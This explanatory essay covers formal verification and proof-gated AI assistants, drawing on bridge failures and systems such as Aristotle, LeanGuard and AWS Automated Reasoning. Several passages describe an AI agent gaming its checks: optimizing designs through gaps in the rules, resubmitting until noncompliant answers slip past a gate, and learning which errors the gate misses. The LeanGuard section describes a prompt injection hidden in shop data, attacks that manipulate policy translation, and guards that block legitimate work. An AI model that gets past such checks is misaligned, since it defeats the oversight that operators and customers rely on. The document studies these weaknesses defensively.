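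With some invented figures, the calculation for the girder could go like this. Girders of this type have an average resistance of 4,500 kNm, with a standard deviation of 400. The largest moment that loads will cause in 50 years averages 2,500 kNm, with a standard deviation of 340. If both are normally distributed and independent, then

β = (4,500 − 2,500) / √(400² + 340²) ≈ 3.8.

The extra concrete adds 750 kNm to the average moment. That lowers β to about 2.4 and raises the probability of failure to almost 0.9%, or 1 in 115. Most such girders would stand for 50 years, so a girder's survival is weak evidence that it met the code.

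Engineers seldom do this calculation for an individual bridge. Code writers choose factors such as 1.35 so that typical designs come close to the target. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, calls this a semi-probabilistic approach. The target is partly an economic choice. JCSS's *Target Reliability* explains that adding material in the right places reduces the expected loss but costs money, so beyond some point adding more isn't worthwhile.

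*P* depends on the assumed distributions, so the figure doesn't mean that one bridge in 14,000 collapses every 50 years. *Reliability Requirements*, a text on structural design, warns that a calculated risk "remains an attribute to the analysis" and is not an absolute property of the structure. Real bridges often have reserves that the analysis omits, for example because neighboring girders take over some of the load from a weak one. On the other hand, the analysis covers mainly random variation in loads and materials, and leaves out human errors such as a forgotten calculation.

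It also leaves out much of what makes bridges fail. Wardhana and Hadipriono counted about 500 failures of American bridges between 1989 and 2000 and attributed 53% to floods and to scour, in which water washes away the riverbed around a foundation. Collisions and overloading accounted for another 20%. A major flood in 1993 inflated the 53% figure, but even so, only a small minority of the bridges failed because an ordinary load met an unusually weak girder. A proof in Lean that *P* is below 1 in 14,000 would not cover failures from other causes.

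### Verified mechanics, numerics and code checks

Almost no real bridge is as simple as the girder. Engineers analyze large bridges with the finite element method, which divides the structure into thousands of small pieces and approximates how each piece deforms. Verifying such an analysis requires proofs about the method, the computer's arithmetic and the rules of the design code.

Sylvie Boldo and colleagues in France have worked on the first two for more than a decade. In 2013 they published a machine-checked proof that bounds the total error, including rounding error, of a C program that simulates a simple wave. They have since formalized the Lax–Milgram theorem in Coq (now Rocq). This theorem guarantees that each equation in a large class, including many that engineers solve with finite elements, has exactly one solution. They have also worked on formalizing the most common type of element.

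Proving bounds on numerical error addresses a real cause of failure. In August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord during a test. The engineers' finite element model had divided some of the walls too coarsely and underestimated the shear stress, which pushes parts of the material past each other, by 47%. After the accident, a more careful analysis of the same design predicted that it would fail at a depth of 62 meters, close to the 65 meters at which it had failed. The equations were correct and the concrete behaved as expected, but the computer's solution to the equations was far from the correct one. A proven bound on the error would have shown that the result was unreliable.

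One way to get such bounds is *interval arithmetic*, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers and always rounds outward. Suppose the girder's span is between 19.9 and 20.1 meters and its design load is between 64 and 71 kilonewtons per meter. The design moment is then at least 64 × 19.9² / 8, which is just over 3,168 kNm, and at most 71 × 20.1² / 8, which is just under 3,586 kNm. Since the upper bound is below 3,600 kNm, the girder passes for every combination of span and load in those ranges.

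Interval methods have existed for decades, but most engineering software doesn't use them. Steve Omohundro, who proposed provable contracts for hardware together with Max Tegmark, considers this a disaster that has led to failures and deaths. He argues in the discussion under Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers' calculations should come with mathematical proofs of their accuracy. The Sleipner accident supports his argument. But interval methods need a range for every input, and if the range for the permanent load is 28 to 33 when the true value is 45, the results are unreliable.

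Automatic checking of design rules is older still. In 1966 the engineer Steven Fenves put parts of the American code for steel buildings into *decision tables*, which list combinations of conditions and what the code requires for each. A computer can search such a table for combinations that no rule covers or that two rules treat differently, much as Catala stops when two definitions conflict. Automatic checks are now part of official approval in some places. Since October 2025, developers of large new building projects in Singapore have had to submit digital models through a system called CORENET X, which automatically checks the models against some of the rules.

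These programs mostly compare a digital model with a list of rules. A Lean certificate would make that comparison more trustworthy, but it would not show how closely the model matches the finished structure or whether the rules cover everything that can destroy it.

### How five bridges failed

Official investigations of real failures give some idea of how much the proofs that Mavani wants from an AI bridge designer would have helped.

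| Bridge | What was missing or wrong | A proof that the bridge met the rules of its time |
|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | The effect of a moving deck on the wind around it | Would probably have gone through |
| Millennium Bridge, 2000 | The way people walk on a swaying deck | Would probably have gone through |
| I-35W, 2007 | The strength of plates at the joints | Would have failed, if it covered the plates |
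| Florida International University, 2018 | The load on one joint and the joint's strength | Would have failed, with correct loads |
| Francis Scott Key, 2024 | Protection against large ships | Would probably have gone through |

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened in July 1940 and twisted apart four months later in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. Its designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push. The three engineers who investigated for the federal government in 1941 found that the bridge could safely resist that push and all the other static forces that designers usually considered. They blamed the deck's extreme flexibility. As the deck twisted, it changed the flow of air around it, and the air then twisted it further.

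Existing physics could explain this effect, and aircraft designers already knew it from wings, but bridge designers' models left it out. The omission had done little harm as long as decks were heavy and stiff. The state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, had planned a deck with trusses 25 feet deep, which would have cost about $11 million. Leon Moisseiff, one of the most respected bridge designers in the country, proposed girders only 8 feet deep. His design met the usual requirements and saved the state several million dollars.

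On June 10, 2000, London's new Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, began to sway from side to side as crowds crossed it. Nobody was hurt, but its operators closed it two days later. The bridge was never close to collapse, so this was a failure of comfort and use.

The engineering firm Arup, which had helped design the bridge, then sent groups of people across it and measured what happened. When a deck moves sideways, people adjust their steps to keep their balance, and in doing so they push the deck in the direction it is already moving. Arup found that this push grows in proportion to the deck's sideways speed, by about 300 newtons per person for every meter per second. Friction and other damping slow the deck, also roughly in proportion to its speed. If the damping amounts to *c* newtons for every meter per second, then *n* people near the middle of the span make the swaying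 grow when

300*n* > *c*.

This explains why the bridge stayed fairly still with up to about 160 people on one span and then began to sway strongly when a few more joined. British design rules at the time covered the vertical force of footsteps but not this sideways effect. Researchers had described it on a Japanese footbridge in 1993, so an engineer could have known about it, but a program that encoded the rules would not have checked for it. Arup raised *c* by installing dampers, and the bridge reopened in 2002.

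**I-35W.** On August 1, 2007, the main span of an eight-lane highway bridge in Minneapolis fell into the Mississippi during the evening rush hour. The part that collapsed was carrying 111 vehicles. Thirteen people died and 145 were injured. *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008), the official report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transportation accidents, traced the collapse to *gusset plates*, flat pieces of steel that connect the beams of a truss where they meet. According to PBS's *I-35W Bridge Collapse* (2008), the plates were only half as thick as they needed to be.

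Here the rules and the physics were adequate. The NTSB concluded that the design firm, Sverdrup & Parcel, had made an error in the 1960s, that its quality control did not ensure that anyone performed the right calculations for the plates, and that state and federal reviewers missed the error. A proof-gated assistant could have prevented this, because it could not have produced a proof for plates half as thick as necessary. Certificates would also have left a better record. In January 2008, the Los Angeles Times article *I-35W bridge part designed too thin* reported that investigators could not find the firm's original calculations.

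The bridge nevertheless stood for 40 years. Workers made it heavier by thickening the deck in 1977 and adding a median barrier and new railings in 1998. On the afternoon of the collapse, a crew preparing to repave the road put equipment, sand and gravel on two closed lanes. The weak plates failed under the combined weight of this load, the traffic and the earlier additions.

Engineers had opportunities to find the error during those years. They calculated in 1979, and again in 1995, how much traffic the bridge could safely carry. But it was common practice to leave gusset plates out of such calculations, because people assumed that the plates were stronger than the beams they joined. If someone had put that practice into Lean, the proof would have gone through. A simple definition shows why:

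```
structure Part where
  load : Nat
  strength : Nat

def Safe (parts : List Part) : Prop :=
  ∀ p ∈ parts, p.load ≤ p.strength

example : Safe [] := by simp [Safe]
```

A bridge is `Safe` if every part on the list is strong enough for its load, and the last line proves that a bridge with an empty list is safe. A list of all the beams in the I-35W truss, without the plates at its 112 joints, would have had the same defect, though less obviously. A proof would have caught the mistake if its specification required a check of every joint, but a specification that followed the practice of the time would have allowed the bridge to be proved safe despite the mistake.

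On March 15, 2018, an unfinished concrete footbridge at Florida International University in Miami collapsed onto a busy road and killed six people. The NTSB found that the designers at FIGG Bridge Engineers had greatly underestimated the force on a joint at one end of the bridge and overestimated the joint's strength. Another firm, Louis Berger, was supposed to check the design independently but missed the errors.

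Lean would have rejected a wrong calculation of the joint's strength, but it would have accepted a wrong load from a faulty analysis unless the proof included the analysis itself. The deaths resulted from both the design errors and the decisions made after the joint cracked. The cracks appeared weeks before the collapse and grew to about 40 times the size that engineers normally accept. On the morning of March 15, the people responsible discussed them at a meeting, where FIGG's engineers said the cracks were not a safety concern. The road stayed open that afternoon while a crew tightened steel rods inside the cracked part of the bridge.

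A certificate could even have made this worse. An engineer who believes a proof has established the strength of a joint may see a crack in it as cosmetic. But if the theorem is valid and the concrete is cracking, one of the theorem's assumptions is probably false.

On March 26, 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power as it left Baltimore and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed within seconds. Six men who had been repairing the road died. The bridge had opened in 1977, and AASHTO did not publish its method for calculating the risk of ship collisions until 1991. American rules then required new bridges to meet a limit on this risk, but owners of older bridges did not have to calculate it, and the Key Bridge's owner had not done so.

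After the Key Bridge collapsed, the NTSB calculated that its risk of collapse from ship collisions had been about 0.3% a year, almost 30 times the 1 in 10,000 that AASHTO accepts for the most important bridges. At a constant 0.3% a year, the probability of a collapse over 50 years would have been about 14%, compared with the 0.007% that the Eurocodes aim for under ordinary loads. A perfect proof about the bridge's girders would have addressed a negligible part of the total risk.

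The Key Bridge is also the case where a fairly simple calculation would have helped most. In March 2025, the NTSB urged the owners of 68 other bridges to calculate the risk from ship collisions. A formal tool could make such calculations routine, but only after someone includes ship collisions in the specification.

### Omohundro's case for encoding engineers' rules

Dickson wrote that formal methods would at best give guarantees about rough approximations of physical behavior over short periods. In the discussion under his post, which is probably where Mavani found the bridge example, Omohundro replied that the world has about five million bridges, that some have lasted for centuries, and that failures are rare enough to make the news. He argued that engineers achieve this with precise rules, equations and tables of material properties, and that they know when their models apply. He said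 an AI system that designs bridges should follow the same rules. If people wrote the rules and the design in Lean, they could prove that the design follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer.

Another commenter objected that this misjudges why the rules work. They usually lead to a sound bridge when the person following them wants to build one. The commenter claimed that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could easily design one that followed every rule, by searching for places where the rules allow bad engineering. The commenter also doubted that the rules are precise enough to prove that a design follows them.

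Many design-code checks, including the one on the girder, are perfectly precise, so the doubt about precision seems too sweeping. But design codes also rely on people in a way that no inequality captures. According to *Eurocode Training*, a manual from the engineering software maker SCIA, the basic Eurocode assumes that qualified and experienced people choose the structural system and design the structure. Accounting principles similarly assume that a company's managers are honest, and the auditors in *United States v. Simon* knew that this was false of Continental.

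Omohundro replied that the first argument was meant only to answer Dickson's remark about rough approximations, and conceded that today's engineering rules probably would not withstand a powerful adversary. Omohundro still sees two advantages in the formal version: people can be sure that a design follows the rules, and they no longer depend on an expert who may be incompetent or corrupt. The I-35W collapse supports the first advantage, because a firm and two levels of government all failed to notice a missing calculation.

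Against adversaries, Omohundro proposes to prove safety for every action that a specified class of adversaries could take. One method is *branch and bound*, which divides the possible actions into regions, calculates a worst case for each, and divides a region further if its worst case is too bad. Suppose an attacker may park a 400-kilonewton truck anywhere on the 20-meter girder, and the girder has 2,300 kNm of resistance left for it. If we treat the truck as a single point at a distance *x* from the nearer support, it causes a moment of 400 × *x* × (20 − *x*) / 20. To get an upper bound for a region, take the largest value of each factor separately:

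| Distance from the nearer support | Upper bound on the moment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 m | 2,000 kNm | Safe |
| 5 to 10 m | 3,000 kNm | Divide further |
| 5 to 7.5 m | 2,250 kNm | Safe |
| 7.5 to 10 m | 2,500 kNm | Divide further |
| 7.5 to 8.75 m | 2,187.5 kNm | Safe |
| 8.75 to 10 m | 2,250 kNm | Safe |

The four safe regions cover half the girder, and the other half is symmetrical, so the girder can carry the truck at every position. No series of tests could establish that, because there are infinitely many positions. But the result assumes that an attacker has only one truck, weighing at most 400 kilonewtons, and doesn't weaken the steel.

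The designer in the commenter's objection has many more options than an attacker with a truck, because the designer chooses the structure. To rule out every bad design, the specification would have to cover every way a bridge can fail. Tacoma Narrows suggests that a designer can produce an unsafe bridge without bad intentions. Moisseiff wanted a safe bridge, but in looking for a cheaper one he designed a deck so light that the usual rules no longer ensured safety. An AI system looking for the cheapest design with a valid proof would search much harder than Moisseiff did, and it would treat every saving on something the rules don't mention as an improvement.

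One precaution is to restrict the system to the kinds of bridge for which the rules have a long record, by adding limits on span, weight and slenderness to the theorem's conditions. Omohundro's argument from five million successful bridges is strongest for designs that resemble them. But the assistant must then abstain on unusual designs, where an engineer might most want its help.

Proofs about a design also don't cover construction and use. Omohundro acknowledges that people now rely on tests and records, which others can falsify. He expects robots and "digital twins", detailed computer models of particular physical objects, to extend formal rules from raw materials to maintenance. Such a system could have caught the extra concrete on the girder if someone or something had weighed or measured it. The fault on the *Dali* would have been harder to catch. In November 2025 the NTSB traced the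 ship's first blackout to a single loose wire, which a misplaced label had kept from fitting properly into its terminal. A digital twin would have shown that wire as connected unless a sensor or an inspector had tested the connection.

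## How assistants that require a proof are built

Since 2025, several teams have built or proposed systems along the lines of Mavani's finance assistant. They handle mathematics, trading, customer service, patents and taxes, and most of them go through roughly the same steps:

| Step | Who or what usually does it | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the policy into formal rules | A language model | The rules compile |
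| Review the rules | People | Nothing formal, though they may find mistakes |
| Turn a question or action into facts and a claim | A language model, or a program that reads a database | The claim is well formed |
| Search for a proof | A language model or a solver | Nothing, and it doesn't need to |
| Check the proof | Lean's kernel or a solver | The claim follows from the rules and facts |
| Answer, refuse or return "undetermined" | An ordinary program | No answer gets out without an accepted proof, if nothing bypasses the check |

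Mistakes in the search for a proof do no harm, but mistakes in the rules, the facts or the claim can end up in a certified answer. The designs differ mainly in how they deal with these mistakes.

### Aristotle and the nearly formal question

The pattern works best in mathematics, as in Aristotle, the system Mavani starts from. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) reports that the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated each problem into a formal statement by hand, and Aristotle did the rest.

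A language model first drafts an ordinary proof, splits it into lemmas (small intermediate theorems) and translates them into Lean. A search program then tries to prove each lemma. At every step, a model suggests the next command, and Lean runs it and returns whatever is left to prove. One command may leave several goals, for example one for each case. Aristotle works on the hardest goal first, because the proof fails unless all of them succeed. It also tries to prove the opposite of each goal, so that it can give up early on false ones. If the main theorem remains unproved, the model keeps the lemmas that Lean accepted and writes new ones. (For geometry, Aristotle uses a separate program outside Lean.)

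Errors in a draft proof do little damage. In one draft, the model confused sequences that decrease at every step with sequences that decrease at some point, and Aristotle repaired the argument while translating it into Lean. Since people had already settled the problem statement, no mistake in the draft could change what Aristotle had to prove.

The results are much worse when a machine also translates the problems. In a test reported in *Euclean* (2026), Aristotle worked on 100 geometry problems that software had translated into Lean. It proved 25 and left 19 unresolved. The other 56 were false as written or trivial because of a mistranslation.

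Harmonic now sells Aristotle as a tool for verifying programs and chip designs. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle* page, a compiler that contains no AI translates the user's code into Lean. Users can write the property they want verified as part of the code, or describe it in plain English, such as "The response is never longer than the request", and let AI write the theorem. Only the property can therefore start out in English, whereas in a tax or trading assistant the rules and the question usually both do.

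### Translating and reviewing the rules

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, April 2026) proposed using Aristotle to control AI trading systems. One of its sample policies, which bars trades above 10% of "the firm's available daily capital", is almost the same as the trade limit in the first Lean example. In the proposed design, the Lean-Agent Protocol, a compliance officer writes the policy in English, Aristotle translates it into Lean, and the firm stores the compiled version. When the trading system tries to place an order, another program intercepts it, looks up the current capital and formulates the claim that the order satisfies the policy. The order goes out only if Lean accepts a proof of that claim.

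Rashie and Rashi write that this provides "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" and would make a firm "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations". They also write that Aristotle's output is correct "relative to the formalized problem statement". The second claim supports the first only if the Lean policy means the same as the English policy and its data are correct.

These designs rely on Lean to catch bad translations. The example given is Aristotle's confusion about decreasing sequences, but that mistake was in a proof, which Lean could check against a fixed statement. A trading policy translated into Lean is itself a statement, and Lean can't check whether it matches the English. Attackers may also try to manipulate the translation so that a forbidden action appears permitted.

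The paper's other evidence doesn't show how accurate the translations are. Its figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access rules, where a Lean program evaluated requests that were already formal. The protocol is a reasonable design, but nobody has measured its error rate. The first phase of the paper's roadmap is a trial run in which the firm compares Lean's verdicts with those of human reviewers to find out how accurate the translations are.

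In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of their translations of American tax forms into Lean. These forms consist of numbered boxes, each with an instruction. A language model wrote a separate Lean function for every box that needs a calculation. The researchers ran these functions on example tax returns written by people, compared every box, and had the model rewrite any function that gave a different value. They then froze the program, which had more than 10,000 lines, and tested it on returns that accountants had prepared independently.

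The program built with GPT-6 got every return right, while GPT-6 on its own, with web search, got 66% right. Most of this gain came from writing a program instead of working out each return in words. The repair loop added little, since GPT-6 already scored 95% for tax year 2025 when it translated the forms in a single pass. The two methods also seem to have been tested on different sets of returns. The 2025 scores without a program are all multiples of 2%, which fits 50 returns, and those with a program are multiples of 2.5%, which fits 40.

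Lean served here mainly as a programming language, and agreement on some returns does not prove that a function is right for all of them. The test returns exercised only about 73% of the program's branches. The researchers therefore had an AI agent try to prove 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 equivalent to existing reference code. The agent succeeded for 43 and found inputs that gave different results for the other seven. Six of those differences were Claude's mistakes. In the seventh case, the reference code gave some widowed taxpayers a 400,000-dollar benefit where the official instructions specify 200,000, so a function proved equivalent to it would also have been wrong.

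A shorter set of rules makes human review more realistic. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name for controlling customer-service agents. A language model drafted Lean versions of the policies of an online shop, an airline and a phone company. The researchers then corrected the drafts by hand and kept them fixed during the tests. The three Lean policies contain 45 rules in total, in 583 lines, which one person can read in an afternoon. The rules cover only requirements that a program can check when the agent attempts an action, and two of them are stricter than the original text.

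### Where the facts come from

Even with perfect rules, a system still needs a source of facts. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this with NeurASP, a system that solves Sudoku puzzles from pictures. A neural network reads the digits, and a solver fills in the rest. The solution always obeys the rules of Sudoku for the digits the network read, but the system can misread a digit and solve the wrong puzzle.

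Kong and colleagues recommend this division of labor when people can specify the constraints, checking is easy compared with solving, and violations have serious consequences. They list compliance checking as a suitable field. The approach suits limits on trades better than duties to act reasonably, which nobody can specify completely. In Sudoku, a misread digit often makes the puzzle impossible, which reveals the mistake. Most compliance questions lack this safeguard, and a tax return with an income that is wrong by 10,000 dollars is usually still consistent.

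Language models can get better at formalizing the facts of a case. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that translates tax rules into a logic program in advance, then shows the model similar worked cases when it formalizes a new case. This approach greatly improved the system's results on a set of tax problems.

LeanGuard avoids relying on the model for facts wherever it can. Suppose an attacker hides a note in a shop's data that tells the AI agent to use a certain gift card to pay the price difference on an exchange. An unprotected agent may obey. LeanGuard checks the shop's database and finds that the card isn't on the customer's account. It also requires a record that the customer confirmed this exact exchange, and a sentence claiming that the customer agreed doesn't count. The process that creates this record is the weak point.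 In the experiments, another language model acted as the confirmation screen and sometimes produced false confirmations.

Missing facts need special care, as they did for abandoned babies in the British Nationality Act. If a rule forbids refunding an order twice and the refund record is missing, a simple program allows another refund. LeanGuard blocks the action when it can't evaluate a condition, rather than treating the condition as false.

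### The trust boundary

Some facts aren't in any database, so a system has to get them from a language model. Koomullil (2026), in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, draws a *trust boundary* between a model's judgments and the calculations based on them. Machine learning models split a patent claim into its elements and score how well a product matches each one. Lean certifies what the system computes from those scores. Koomullil compares this to a formally verified calculator, which does the arithmetic correctly but can't detect whether the user typed in the wrong numbers.

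Suppose a patent covers a bicycle light with a battery, a motion sensor and a timer that switches the light off. A model reads a rival's product sheet and scores the three elements 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. With equal weights, the product covers 80% of the claim, and Lean can prove that this average is correct. But if "auto-off" on the sheet only means that the light goes out when the battery is low, the last score should have been 0. The certificate would still be valid because it only proves the arithmetic, even though under American law a product normally infringes a patent only if it has every element.

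*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), a follow-up on language models in general, distinguishes *semantic verification*, which would establish that a legal brief is sound or a diagnosis correct, from *computational verification*, which establishes that an output meets a stated specification given the inputs. The certificates provide only computational verification.

This later design also makes the model's judgments easier to find, because they enter Lean as named axioms called *oracles*. An oracle might assume, for example, that the model has correctly judged whether a source supports a claim. Unlike the capital figure in the trade example, an oracle appears in the list of axioms. This does not make it more likely to be true, but it lets an auditor see the assumption and reject the certificate because of it. The list also shows any use of `sorry`, a placeholder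 that lets Lean accept a theorem without a proof.

Both papers label each of their own results according to how well it is supported:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Machine-verified, or "compiled" in the later paper | Lean has checked it |
| Specified | There is a precise statement to prove, but Lean hasn't checked a proof |
| Informal sketch | There is a mathematical argument on paper |
| Architecturally enforced | The data format rules out violations, for example by allowing only scores from 0 to 1 |
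| Architecturally mitigated | Nobody has verified the component, but Lean checks what it produces |
| Conjectural | There is no rigorous argument yet |

The labels are useful because readers who see "formally verified" in a title may assume that more was verified than actually was. In the patent paper, Lean checked the core calculation of coverage, but most of the theorems about its other uses, such as whether a company is free to sell a product, are only sketched informally. The worked example uses an invented patent claim, and there is no court decision to compare it with.

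### Proving each answer or proving the checker

The Lean-Agent Protocol needs a new proof for every order, while LeanGuard relies on one proof made in advance. Its developers wrote a program that decides whether an action is allowed, and separately defined what the rules mean in a logic that can describe sequences of events. They then proved in Lean that the program's decisions agree with that definition for every possible history. LeanGuard therefore only has to run the program each time an agent proposes an action.

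An action is allowed exactly when

(at least one permission applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check failed for lack of data).

Requirements can refer to the past. For example, the agent might have to look up an order before changing it, and be allowed to change it only once.

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, with five fairly small language models. The agents carried out at least 33 actions that the Lean policy forbids when they ran without LeanGuard, and none when they ran with it. The theorem practically guarantees the second result, so it mainly confirms that the researchers connected the software properly.

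A language model judged the conversations against the original English policies. It found violations in 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% when LeanGuard was used and told agents why it had blocked them. Some of the remaining cases were the judge's mistakes, while others involved requirements missing from the Lean version or false confirmations by the simulated screen. Agents completed 70.9% of their tasks with LeanGuard and 72.7% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

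LeanGuard interfered with legitimate work much more in a second benchmark, which tested whether attackers' instructions could make agents do harmful things. It cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers had given them permission only to read data. LeanGuard checks only actions, so it also can't stop an agent from causing harm through what it writes to a customer.

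### When no proof turns up

A system may find no proof because the action breaks a rule, because the encoded rules don't determine whether it is allowed, or because the search missed a proof that exists. The Lean-Agent Protocol labels all three cases "Refuted". This does no harm when the only consequence is a blocked trade. But Rashie and Rashi also want a language model to turn failed proofs into plain-English notices that lenders could send to rejected loan applicants. If the search missed a proof, the notice could wrongly state that the applicant had not met a requirement.

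A system needs a counterexample or a proof of the opposite to show that a claim is false. Aristotle's current version reports one of three outcomes for a property: proved, with the assumptions listed; refuted, with a counterexample the user can run; or unresolved. An assistant for legal questions would need at least these outcomes and should also be able to report that it has proved the encoded rules compatible with either answer.

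Agents later completed 9.1% of the blocked actions properly when LeanGuard told them which rule they had broken, compared with 5.5% when it told them only that the action had not gone through. Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for a small change that would make a blocked action permissible, such as sending a refund to the original payment method, and proves that the policy allows the changed action. It succeeded in 88 of the 252 cases where changing the details could help, but they ran it only on recorded conversations.

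Koomullil's later paper proposes partial answers. Each answer gets the verdict *Certified*, *Partial*, *Residue* or *Abstain*. When the verdict is *Residue*, the system keeps the most valuable set of claims that it can certify and records what it dropped. In one of Koomullil's examples, the parts of a drug recommendation have 95% support overall, but the drug's official label contradicts the claim that the patient's kidneys work well enough for the drug. An average would hide the contradiction. Dropping only the claim about the kidneys would be even worse, because the rest would then look sound. The system therefore also has to drop the recommendation that depends on that claim. When the paper came out, the record that carries these verdicts was only "specified".

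Koomullil tested the components separately. A contradiction check caught every contradiction planted in answers to general-knowledge questions but wrongly blocked 6.4% of good answers. In another test, a Lean-checked gate blocked 67% of unsafe file operations, short of the 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a simple list of forbidden commands. Lean worked correctly, but about a third of the unsafe operations passed because some of the conditions it checked were too narrow to cover them. The log showed which conditions these were.

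### Three promises in one tax question

People who describe these systems often confuse three guarantees: that an answer is true, that it follows from the encoded rules, and that it breaks none of them.

The startup Pramaana Labs (2026) raised $27 million in June for a system that it says "takes AI from probably right to provably right" in fields such as tax and healthcare. The system encodes a field's rules, translates the user's question into a formal statement, and returns either a proof of the answer or the rule that the answer breaks. SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026) reports that experts oversee each field and that a former head of the US tax agency advises on tax. The company says the system has "never produced a confidently wrong verified answer", but its announcement doesn't give the number of questions answered or refused, or explain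 how anyone checked the answers.

*Law And Order*, which has a co-author at Pramaana Labs, includes a function that shows why the meaning of "wrong" matters. For 2025, most Americans who itemize their deductions can deduct up to $40,000 in state and local taxes. The cap falls by 30 cents for every dollar of modified adjusted gross income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. The function uses ordinary adjusted gross income instead, with a comment in the code that the two are about the same. They are identical for most people, but the modified figure adds back certain income earned abroad.

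Suppose a married couple who file jointly paid 45,000 dollars in state and local taxes. Their adjusted gross income is 500,000, and one of them earned another 100,000 abroad that this figure leaves out. They ask for the largest amount they can deduct. By law, their modified income is 600,000, which lowers the cap to 10,000. With the function's version of the rule, Lean accepts both of these theorems:

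```
def cap (income : Nat) : Nat :=
  max 10000 (40000 - 3 * (income - 500000) / 10)

theorem follows : min 45000 (cap 500000) = 40000 := by
  unfold cap
  omega

theorem breaks_no_rule : 25000 ≤ min 45000 (cap 500000) := by
  unfold cap
  omega
```

The first theorem proves that the largest deduction is 40,000 dollars. The second proves only that a deduction of 25,000 is within the limit. The three promises give different results for four possible answers:

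| Answer | True | Follows from the encoded rules | Breaks none of the encoded rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| $25,000 | No | No | Yes |
| $40,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $50,000 | No | No | No |

LeanGuard and the Lean-Agent Protocol are meant to guarantee that an action breaks none of the encoded rules. That is appropriate for a guard, but many different actions can pass, including ones useless to the customer. Pramaana Labs describes a stronger guarantee, under which the system would have to reject 25,000 because it isn't the maximum. But no proof from the encoded rule could lead to the true answer, and an assistant built on that rule would have no reason to ask about income from abroad.

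If the certificate listed "modified income equals adjusted gross income" as an assumption, the couple's accountant could object to it. Otherwise, the couple would receive a valid proof of an answer that is correct under the encoded rule but 30,000 dollars too high under the law.

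## How often such assistants are right, wrong or silent

Even if every released answer is proved to follow from the encoded rules, users need two figures to know how often the system is wrong or silent. The first is the share of released answers that are false acceptances, which the checker passed although they break the actual requirement. The second is the system's *coverage*, the share of cases in which it answers instead of abstaining.

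Suppose a finance assistant drafts 10,000 answers, and 9,000 of them comply with the rules. The gate passes 70% of the compliant answers and 1% of the others. Now suppose the same gate checks a worse assistant, only half of whose answers comply:

| | 90% of drafts comply | 50% of drafts comply |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant answers released | 6,300 | 3,500 |
| False acceptances | 10 | 50 |
| Share of released answers that are wrong | 0.16% | 1.4% |
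| Compliant answers withheld | 2,700 | 1,500 |
| Coverage | 63.1% | 35.5% |

The gate is exactly as good as before, but a released answer is now about nine times as likely to be wrong. If a share *p* of the drafts comply, and the gate passes a share *r* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then the share of released answers that are wrong is

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A company that publishes only *f* therefore hasn't told its customers how far they can rely on an answer.

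### The cost of silence

In the first case the gate withholds 3,690 answers, and 73% of them comply, so it would usually be wrong to treat an abstention as a sign of a violation. If an employee needs ten minutes to check each withheld answer, checking them all takes 615 hours. A delayed trade may cost the firm little, but a benefits office that stays silent leaves people without money they are entitled to. Employees with a long queue may also start to approve withheld answers without reading them, which would remove the gate's protection.

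A low error rate on a test may not carry over to real use, partly because the share of compliant drafts can change. A gate's mistakes also tend to cluster, because one misread rule gives the wrong result in every case it affects. The tax function that ignored income from abroad would make no mistakes on a test without such income, but many in an office that serves Americans who work overseas.

Another reason is that an assistant can resubmit after a rejection. If the gate passes 1% of noncompliant answers and the assistant submits ten independent versions of a noncompliant answer, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Revising rejected answers is a standard feature of these systems, and an assistant that learns which errors the gate misses will get noncompliant answers through more often than this.

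### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Since August 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) has sold a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A language model first translates the policy into formal rules, which experts can review and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models (three in the main tests) separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. An SMT solver compares the translations, and by default the check continues only if all of them support the same claim. The solver then checks that claim against the rules.

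| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the rules and the premises |
| Invalid | The conclusion contradicts them |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion may be true or false, depending on facts the answer leaves out |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations don't agree enough |
| No translations | The rules have no variables for what the text is about |
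| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long |

One of the paper's examples is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half of the resulting fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar and come in packs of five. Seniors who use credits get only 25% off. A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers that it isn't.

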